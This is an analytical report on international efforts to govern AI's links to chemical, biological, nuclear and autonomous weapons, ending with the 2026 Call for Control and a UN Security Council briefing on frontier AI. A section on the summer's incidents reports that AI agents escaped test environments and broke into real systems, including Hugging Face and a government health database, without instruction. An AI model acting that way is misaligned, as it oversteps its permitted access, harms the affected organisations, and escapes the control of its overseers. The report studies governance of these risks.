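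The EU spoke for its 27 members and 15 other countries, so its statement was the closest thing to a joint statement by governments on AI. Other speakers supported the work in general terms. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) described the "dual nature" of AI as a tool for peaceful chemistry and a source of new risks. Korea welcomed the working group and looked forward to its recommendations. It had hosted the Seoul summit but did not mention the Seoul statement or its plan for thresholds.

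*NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025), a joint statement by civil-society groups, called for "proactive measures" against threats from AI under the treaty. It did not commit any government to act.

The Executive Council discussed the subject again in March 2026, when the working group's report was available to delegates. The secretariat gave a briefing and eighteen delegations spoke, but the Council's record again shows no decision. The Council did not formally "note" the report, as it did many other documents at that session, perhaps because Arias had not yet endorsed it.

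The statements show some of the disagreements that a decision would have had to settle. The European Union (2026) welcomed the advisory board's recommendations and offered further voluntary funding. The Czech Republic (2026) described the problem more strongly, saying that AI and other new technologies were "reshaping chemical weapons practices", and wanted the secretariat to monitor them. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government, which had helped pay for an OPCW research competition on AI, also welcomed the recommendations.

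India (2026) only took note of the recommendations. It first wanted member states to consult on the cost and the effect on the secretariat's structure and priorities. India also promoted the Trusted AI Commons, from its New Delhi summit a month earlier, as a useful approach for the CWC because it would lower "barriers to AI adoption". In 2023, the White House and the G7 had used almost the same phrase to warn that AI might lower barriers for people seeking weapons. Both effects are possible, and which one a delegation emphasizes is a good indication of what it would accept.

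In October 2025 the US ambassador, Shampaine, had already praised the working group's experts in *Emerging Technology* and hoped that AI could remain "an apolitical, technical topic" at the OPCW. She warned against using technical forums to advance political messages or initiatives. The working group's report largely stayed technical and apolitical, though its mandate already favored that approach.

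### How one state can stop a text

Under both treaties, states prefer to decide by consensus, which means that no government formally objects. A delegation that dislikes a sentence can still let it pass by staying silent.

If consensus fails, the conference of the CWC's parties can adopt a decision on a matter of substance after a 24-hour delay, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights in this way, by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. A state that expects to lose may therefore "dissociate" itself, which puts its disagreement on record without blocking the text. The November 2025 conference adopted the budget even though Russia dissociated itself from it, and adopted the organisation's annual report even though China, Iran and Russia did the same.

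Even in The Hague, a group that insists on consensus can fail to reach a decision. A working group on the rules for electing the Executive Council told the same conference that strong differences had kept it from agreeing on a recommendation. The conference extended the group's mandate by a year.

The BWC's working group needs consensus to adopt its report. Its chair can circulate drafts and remove passages that delegations reject, but if one of the treaty's 189 parties still objects at the end of the session, the group has no agreed recommendations. It can then adopt only a record of its meetings, try again later, or let the chair publish a summary in the chair's own name. A government can also block one item to get something it wants on another, so a proposal that nobody opposes may fail with the rest of a package.

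The most damaging failure came in July 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the BWC. The treaty's parties had spent more than six years negotiating it. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Other governments could not adopt it without American consent, and the negotiations never resumed.

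A respectable argument for requiring consensus is that an agreement on AI adopted against the wishes of the United States or China would have little effect on the countries where developers build the most capable models. Consensus also keeps powerful states from imposing texts on small ones. The drawback is that the least willing state limits what everyone else can agree to, and a state with something to hide has the same power to object as one with an honest concern.

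### The working group in Geneva

The BWC's parties created their working group in December 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. On 7 December 2026, the group opened a week-long session at which members hoped to agree on a report. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that advances in AI and biotechnology were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and faster to use, and that "Technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

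Guterres said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science and technology, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and a way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Delegates in the group were discussing proposals that broadly matched his list: a mechanism to review scientific advances, measures to improve cooperation and assistance, and "a path" towards stronger compliance and verification. Any agreed recommendations would go to the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, for adoption.

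Guterres was using AI as a new reason for these proposals, which are old reforms. None of them is a rule about AI, and governments had argued over verification for decades before chatbots existed. AI is a sensible reason to revive them, because a standing scientific body could tell the parties whether AI was making biological weapons easier to produce, which the governments at Bletchley had been unable to establish. But AI models change within months, and such a body would take years to set up.

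The secretary-general's warning also has less formal weight than its prominence suggests, because he can urge governments to act but cannot endorse a text on their behalf. He asked them to agree on the report and to give any new mechanisms "the people and resources they need to succeed", but he did not ask them for any promise about AI models. The request for people and resources matters because the parties could create a science body and leave it almost without staff, as they have done with the support unit.

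Researchers had made similar points during the autumn. In *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, Lopez Conte (2026) described meetings that the UN's disarmament research institute held on scientific advice and practical tools for the treaty. Two weeks before the December session, in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argued that new measures should cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

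### The American verification proposal

On 23 September 2025, US president Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The proposal was a surprise because the United States had rejected the 2001 protocol and Trump had little liking for UN projects. He did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it raised an alarm.

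AI could help with some of the work. Software can compare scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and the parties' yearly reports, and point out inconsistencies. It can work in many languages and faster than the BWC's support unit could.

The harder problem is getting the information. The OPCW's experts can propose AI for processing declarations because the CWC obliges its members to make them and lets inspectors check them on site. The BWC has no equivalent duty and no inspectors, so if a program flagged a suspicious laboratory, governments would still be arguing about what goes on inside. Even a visit may not settle the question, because the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic faced a version of this difficulty in September 2026, when it reported that it had blocked apparent attempts to use its Claude models for biological weapons research. As Prior notes, the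 company acknowledged that such research can also have legitimate medical purposes.

Trust is another obstacle. An accused government would want to know what data the system was trained on and who could change it. If the United States supplied the model and the intelligence, Russia and China would have obvious grounds to reject a result they disliked. Any of the 189 parties could delay the design if all of them had to approve it.

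Trump's promise and Shampaine's warning two weeks later can be reconciled, because both treat AI as a tool for enforcing existing bans without inviting an international body to set rules for AI companies. The US administration later rejected that idea outright in New Delhi.

Fourteen months after the president's speech, the BWC did not include the promised system. Guterres told the December 2026 session that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, and delegates were discussing a path towards one. American officials may have continued to develop the idea, and a future verification scheme might well use AI. But the speech did not settle the political dispute over what states must reveal, and software alone cannot settle it.

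### Has the machinery helped?

The OPCW has done more about AI than the BWC's parties, in large part because of its staff and budget. Its working group had a chair, a defined set of questions, money and an end date, and it published its report within three months of finishing. The ministers in Seoul made nobody responsible for their threshold proposals, which never appeared. The comparison is slightly unfair to the ministers, because describing how AI affects chemistry is easier than getting 27 governments to agree on when a risk becomes severe.

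The two treaties differ less in what governments themselves have agreed. CWC members have inspectors, reporting duties and a voting rule that prevents one state from blocking a decision, but they decided nothing about AI at either the November 2025 conference or the March 2026 Council session. The consensus rule cannot explain this, and neither can a full agenda, since AI had its own item both times. More likely, member states were content to let the secretariat study the subject while they worked out what burdens it might impose on them.

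The inspectors' powers also cover only part of this problem. They can visit a chemical plant, take samples and compare them with a declaration. But the CWC does not require states to declare AI models, and the OPCW has no routine right to examine a developer's tests or safeguards. Its present powers are therefore most useful after somebody has gone from using a chatbot to working with chemicals. A list of warning signs might help national authorities notice earlier, if companies share what they see.

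Inspections may not be enough to find a small group of terrorists making a poison. The OPCW makes about 240 industrial inspections a year, mostly at plants that governments have declared, and such a group would try to avoid using a plant or declaring its work. Police, customs officers and chemical suppliers would have a better chance of finding it. The CWC still helps indirectly, because the OPCW can train the people who enforce each member's national ban.

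### The five questions

The working group's report of March 2026 is the most detailed text on AI from either treaty body, though experts wrote it and governments have not adopted it.

1. **Who endorsed it?** No state. Fifteen experts from fourteen countries agreed on it. At the Council in March 2026 the EU and Britain welcomed the recommendations and India took note of them, while the director-general's endorsement was still to come.
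2. **Which weapons are named?** Chemical weapons, including new toxic chemicals that the treaty's lists do not mention. The recommendations are not limited to non-state actors.
3. **What is promised?** Nothing. The experts recommend sixteen steps, nearly all of them for the OPCW and its secretariat, and none that would require AI developers to test or restrict their models.
4. **By when?** The recommendations have no deadlines.
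5. **Who checks?** The experts gave nobody that job. The Executive Council can ask the secretariat what it has done, and member states decide how much money it gets to do it.

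## Statements on military AI and nuclear weapons

The parties to the chemical and biological treaties have given up the weapons those treaties ban, so a statement about AI and those weapons places few new limits on their armed forces. Promises about military AI could limit them more, because many of the governments making these promises own drones, missiles or nuclear warheads and intend to keep them. Since 2023 governments have endorsed general principles for military AI, pledged to leave nuclear decisions to humans, and argued in Geneva over weapons that select their own targets.

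### The American declaration

The US State Department announced a declaration on military AI on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) reports that no other state publicly signed that version. American officials then negotiated a new text with other governments. By 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened, 32 states had endorsed it. Later that month, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined the United States. The total had reached 54 states by March 2024, when the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel did not endorse it.

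The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures that states "should" take. They include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, testing, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The measures apply to far more than weapons, because "military AI capabilities" include payroll and recruitment software, as Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration.

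After listing the measures, the endorsing states say they "will" implement them and "release appropriate information" about how they do so. This wording is firmer than that of the safety paragraphs ministers endorsed in Seoul six months later. But six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state decides what is appropriate. States should also make the design of their systems auditable, but only by their own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks stress that this gives outsiders no right to inspect the systems.

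The United States gave up very little. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's existing ethical principles, and their example of senior oversight is a review that a Pentagon directive already required. Endorsers without such rules may have had more to change. Depp wanted the United States to recruit governments that would not otherwise follow the principles, since talking only to those who already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm".

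The February version had also said that states should keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons, as DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported at the time. The negotiators dropped this measure. According to Depp, the resistance came from governments that thought agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would make the weapons look legitimate. So the opposition came from states that wanted nuclear weapons abolished, not from a nuclear power that refused to be bound.

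### The military AI summits

The meeting in The Hague was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. Each summit has produced its own non-binding text, separate from the American declaration.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Russia, Israel |
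| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | about 60 | China, Russia |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |

The figure for The Hague comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, which counted every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia among the endorsers. According to TechSpot, the hosts had not invited Russia, and Israel attended without signing. REAIM's Call to Action (2023) mostly lists things the participants recognise. They acknowledge the danger of adopting AI before enough testing and the "military disadvantage" of adopting it too late. Their clearest promise is to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions.

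China endorsed the earlier Call to Action but not the Blueprint in Seoul, Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Blueprint is more detailed than the Call to Action, but its endorsers use the word "commit" only for further discussions, dialogue and help with building expertise.

Of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit in Spain, 35 signed the declaration on the closing day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 signatories later that month and noted that this was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China had endorsed. The undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 countries, three of which (France, Britain and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons.

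REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) invites states and others to keep audit trails, report incidents, assess risks before deployment and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These steps are more practical than those in the earlier texts. A government could have found gaps by comparing its own procedures with the list, so it isn't obvious that the drafters made the text easier to endorse.

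The United States had explained its general position three months earlier, when it voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called the country the "gold standard" for military use. But it also welcomed talks outside the UN, and the REAIM summits are outside the UN, so its objection to the UN doesn't explain why it stayed out at A Coruña.

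China's stated position was nearly the opposite. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China wanted weapons to remain under human control and the UN to play its "due role" in governance. The two largest military powers both declined to join the declaration, but they disagreed about where such texts should come from.

Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues for continuing the summits anyway. Middle powers could use them to share expertise and set rules for themselves, regardless of how far Washington and Beijing take part. This would help armies that are only starting to buy AI, but it would do little about an arms race between the absent powers. RSIS also considered it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

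### The clause on weapons of mass destruction

Governments rarely address both AI that helps people obtain weapons and AI in existing arsenals in a single sentence, but paragraph 5 of REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) does. The endorsers first state the need to prevent AI "from being used to contribute to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction" by "state and non-state actors including terrorist groups". They then address human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

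Less than four months earlier, ministers at the AI summit South Korea hosted in the same city had named only chemical and biological weapons, and only non-state actors. The Blueprint's wording also covers nuclear weapons and governments' secret programmes. Military and foreign ministries may have been more used to discussing proliferation by states.

The clause is broader in scope but weakly worded. The endorsers invite everyone to "stress the need" for prevention, which puts the clause on the second step of the ladder, and they do not say what a developer or an army should do. The clause is absent from the later Pathways, which contain nothing on weapons of mass destruction, although the endorsers "take note" of a report by the summits' own expert commission. That commission had recommended barring AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for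 Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

The nuclear half of paragraph 5 repeats, nearly word for word, the measure that was removed from the American declaration in 2023. It adds the phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which was probably meant to reassure the governments that had feared the measure would make nuclear weapons look legitimate.

### Human control over nuclear use

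The promise is older than either text. France, Britain and the United States had made it in a joint statement, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) lists a 2022 working paper that the three states submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement" and called this long-standing policy.

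On 16 November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had declined to endorse the Blueprint two months earlier, but it evidently could accept human control in some form.

The Western governments' promise is broader because it includes actions critical to "informing" a decision, which should cover the early-warning systems that detect incoming missiles. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. If a program wrongly detects an attack and a president with a few minutes to respond orders a launch, the launch would not violate the US–China statement, because a human would have made the decision.

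The promise is narrow, which helps explain why the presidents could agree to it. Leaders have strong reasons to keep the power to launch for themselves, and neither country was publicly planning to hand it to a machine. The promise requires no new equipment, shared data or inspections, and it creates no channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also leaves "human control" undefined, so neither side had to decide how much of its warning and planning software the promise might cover.

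The sentence leaves out almost everything that verification would need. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from a missile whether an officer or a program will give the order to fire it. They would have to examine nuclear command, control and communications, the network that detects attacks, advises leaders and transmits orders. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* describes these systems as isolated and opaque by design, and notes that nuclear states have been consistently reluctant to reveal anything about them. One reason is that a rival who understood the network would know better how to blind or disable it. Even if inspectors were given access, a government could change the software after they left.

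Even with full access, an inspector could confirm that an officer has to approve each of the system's recommendations, but not that the officer would ever refuse one. RSIS warns that operators under pressure may rely too much on a machine's advice because it looks more objective than a colleague's. Test results would help the inspector only a little, because there are few real cases to train or test such a system on, and one that does well in simulations may fail in a crisis.

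In autumn 2025 France repeated the three Western states' commitment on behalf of all three, including the United States under Donald Trump, so the pledge has survived a change of government there. In 2024 Depp found no statement on human control from three other nuclear states, India, Pakistan and Israel. He also expected resistance from Russia, which he described as championing nuclear systems "that blur the line of human control".

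### The General Assembly resolution

Six states without nuclear weapons (Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico) drafted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations record of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

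In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the members take note of both the US–China and the French–British promises, then ask for three further things:

- The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over the whole command, control and communications system, not just the decision to launch.
- It urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to affirm that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.
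- It asks those states to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", what they have done.

"Demands" is stronger than any verb on the ladder, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. None of the 118 governments has nuclear weapons, so they were making a demand of other states that would have required nothing of their own forces.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among those voting against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

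Their reasons varied. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. In the next sentence it repeated the three countries' promise of human control. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first, according to RSIS, and China's reasoning resembled that of the three Western states. Pakistan complained that the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose.

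The Western explanation is a little weak, because the members mention a benefit in the preamble, AI's possible use in verifying disarmament. The three governments presumably wanted recognition of its use in their own forces. The vote suggests that they objected less to the principle than to having others define it and ask for reports on it. RSIS sees the main gain as a forum for further discussion, since the Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. This seems right, though the nuclear states may not contribute much to a forum that none of them supported.

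### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon can find, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts particular arms and has 128 parties. A group of government experts has led the discussions since 2017. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding.

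Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe growing support for a two-tier scheme. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war, and restrict the rest. They had not agreed on which weapons belong in which tier, and much of the argument was about definitions:

- **"Lethal".** China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep this word in the description of the weapons. Most others feared a loophole for weapons that only injure people or destroy objects.
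- **"Identify".** India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to leave out guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand and others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word might narrow the rules too much.
- **"Context-appropriate human control and judgment".** Most states accepted this phrase from the group's chair. Austria and Pakistan argued that the laws of war already require such control by implication. The United States regarded it as useful guidance, not a legal duty.

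Bruun and colleagues point out that these technical disputes reflect states' interests in how broad the rules should be. A government that makes a certain missile has a practical reason to care about the word "identify", since the wording could affect whether the rules cover that missile.

By then most states wanted to move towards negotiations. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the group's draft. That December the General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to call for the experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States switched its vote from yes to no. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

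The conference's members committed to developing rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) explains in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that they left the experts to recommend whether the rules should have legal force. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

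This is some progress, because the experts now have to produce rules, not just elements of them, by a set date. But they still have to reach consensus, and the governments that resisted a treaty will take part. Bruun and colleagues had identified two ways around such a deadlock, a vote in the General Assembly or a separate treaty outside the UN, like those on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Either would be quicker to agree because it wouldn't need the objectors' consent. But it would also leave the objectors' weapons unrestricted, which is a major drawback when the objectors include the United States and Russia.

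### When the promise restricts its author

The clauses on terrorists and chatbots were based on forecasts and companies' tests. Officials chose to address a harm that other people might cause, and left most of the work on it to developers. Military AI reached the agenda because armies were already using it, and the states with the most military AI to restrict helped negotiate all of the wording.

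States mostly accepted limits that they already observed or that barely affected them. The American declaration drew on Pentagon practice, and the US–China sentence rules out something neither leader was known to want. Governments argued for years over the scope of rules that might have restricted real equipment, as they did in Geneva. The strongest demands came from states with less to lose from restrictions, such as the sponsors of the nuclear resolution.

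Owning weapons doesn't fully explain which statements a state supports. France and Britain endorsed the Pathways, and Pakistan joined the call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Promises about misuse also burden some states more than others, because limits on AI models fall on the companies of a few countries, above all the United States. But a government that restricts its own weapons also has to trust its rivals to do the same, so verification matters much more for military promises. None of these texts provides it.

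Governments have usually addressed civilian and military AI in separate statements. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 produced a main statement that excluded military uses and a separate declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. This separation let more governments endorse the civilian text, and it may also be why a clause as broad as the Blueprint's paragraph 5 remains unusual.

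### The five questions

| Question | Principles for military AI | Human control over nuclear use | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed it? | 54 states for the American declaration by March 2024; 57, about 60 and 45 for the three summit texts | The US and Chinese presidents; separately France, Britain and the United States. 118 states voted for the UN resolution, none of them nuclear-armed | The parties to the 1981 convention, by consensus, in November 2026 |
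| Which weapons are named? | Military AI of every kind; only the Blueprint names weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear weapons; the UN resolution covers the whole command system | Lethal autonomous weapons, with the definition in dispute |
| What is promised? | Ten measures that states "will" implement, and summit texts that mostly invite or recognise | Human control over the decision to use them; the Western promise also covers informing and executing it | Work on a set of rules, with legal force undecided |
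| By when? | No deadline | No deadline | 2028 |
| Who checks? | Each state's own officials | Nobody; the resolution only asks for voluntary reports | Nobody yet; the experts must first agree on the rules |

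## The Call for Control and the Paris Call of 2026

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 deal with AI models built by companies rather than with military weapons. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway and Finland had initiated. It names no weapon and is mainly about AI that escapes human control. On 9 November, six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which brought back CBRN misuse as a concern, alongside cyberattack and loss of control.

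### The summer's incidents

During the summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and broken into real computer systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's account of one case, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

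These cases made loss of control a more concrete concern. In 2023 Amodei had told US senators that it was too abstract for policymakers to address directly, and in Seoul the ministers had wanted more data on models that act by themselves. By September 2026 loss of control had identifiable victims, including a government. The evidence for the risk of biological misuse still came largely from tests, forecasts and the attempts that Anthropic said it had blocked.

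When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers without being instructed to, the incident is both a security breach and a failure of control. Governments that had worried about only one now had a reason to act on the other.

The leaders describe the incidents in the third paragraph of the Call for Control, before making any requests, which is good evidence that the incidents shaped it. They also cite warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks, so the incidents were not the only cause. The evidence for a link to the Paris Call is weaker, because its signatories mention no incident, though they promise measures that fit what had happened.

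### What the leaders asked for in September

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) runs to fewer than 300 words, not counting the names. The leaders state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and then make three requests.

The first request is for companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd here, because only a government can make testing compulsory for a company, and the government leaders making the request did not promise to legislate.

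The second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in all regions access to scientific expertise. This request is the closest the leaders come to making a promise, because they are partly addressing themselves.

The third is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution". It could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The ministers in Seoul had planned to identify thresholds without settling what should happen when a model passed one. The leaders propose that states meet when this happens, but they don't explain who would set the thresholds. The institution would therefore depend on the work of identifying thresholds, which 27 governments had already failed to finish.

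This goes well beyond the New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". But it is weak as a promise because it requests action without setting any deadlines. That probably made it easier to collect signatures. The signatories were mostly heads of state or government, along with three foreign ministers and the Commission president. They came from Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore as well as Europe. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France did not sign.

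The leaders do not mention biological, chemical or nuclear dangers. A government could read "serious risks to safety and security" as covering weapons, or treat help with a pathogen as one of the capability thresholds, but the text does not require either. Nine of the endorsing countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates) had accepted the words "chemical or biological weapons" in Seoul, so an objection to that wording is unlikely to explain the omission.

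### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

Two days later, on 23 September, France held a briefing for ministers as the Security Council's president for the month. New York University's Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

France had to explain why the subject belonged before the Council, which deals with threats to international peace and not with technology policy. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, meaning knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This resembles the reasoning behind Resolution 1540 of 2004, in which the Council treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors as a matter of peace and security. Although the summer's incidents had put loss of control at the top of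 the agenda, France relied on the older danger of weapons proliferation to establish the Council's jurisdiction.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported for the Associated Press. Four outside experts spoke:

- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, listed three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He also called for licences for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
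- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
- Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did. He warned against fear-based stories about AI and argued for open-source tools, on the grounds that the greatest danger lay in a few companies or countries holding all the power.
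- Amodei asked governments to begin with agreements narrow enough for every country to support.

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman telling the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were admitting that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

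### Amodei's narrow agreement

Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes two further proposals. The first is that states should have systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying one another's commitments. The second is common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security.

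The order resembles his 2023 advice to the Senate to start with nearer dangers as practice for later ones. But he now named loss of control alongside biological misuse as one of two main risks, both serious enough for the Security Council.

A ban of this kind is appealing because nearly all states have already renounced biological weapons, and no government would want to defend a right to design them with a chatbot. The proposal might also suit the US government, since Donald Trump told the General Assembly a year earlier that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of AI.

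The BWC and Resolution 1540 already cover this conduct, whatever tools people use. If the new agreement only repeated them with the words "using AI" added, it would create no new obligations for terrorists or governments. The BWC also has no way to verify compliance, and a ban on one method of breaking it would have the same gap.

The agreement would add something if it required governments to make developers test their models, or to keep dangerous models off the market until they had adequate safeguards. But then it would no longer be narrow. Governments would have to decide how much help from a model is too much, a question the Seoul threshold work left open, and the burden would fall mainly on American companies.

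Amodei seems to have anticipated part of this objection, since his second and third proposals, on verification and testing, would put duties on Anthropic and its competitors. The ban alone would mostly affect people who were already criminals. It is therefore best understood as an easy first step whose value depends on the harder steps after it, and there is a risk that governments would take only the first.

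### Washington, Beijing and Moscow

The United States opposed new international controls of any kind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". He did not object to dialogue, but the Center on International Cooperation quotes him as warning that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

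China took nearly the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving equal weight to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised China's position as a call for shared global governance. That position is easier to hold in a general debate than in negotiations over inspecting Chinese laboratories, and China had signed neither the Seoul statement on weapons nor the Call for Control.

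Russia agreed that humans must control AI, but its deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia also objected to the Council as a forum. In *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ* (2026), the legal news agency RAPSI reports the Russian mission's complaint that Western states dominate the Council. The mission expected those states to use the Council to protect their lead in AI, at the expense of specialised forums open to all.

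A binding resolution on AI is unlikely for now because the United States rejects the aim, Russia rejects the setting, and either can veto it. Russia also insists on talks between governments, which would rule out a text like the one France later hosted, signed by chief executives as well as presidents.

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did agree on something smaller. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of the Council meeting. Before the visit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was describing "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

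A channel like this is compatible with American hostility to governance because it does not limit anyone's models. Each side would only have to tell the other when something had gone wrong. The channel would be most useful if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's systems, since the victim would otherwise have to guess whether it was under attack. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons created no way to exchange such messages.

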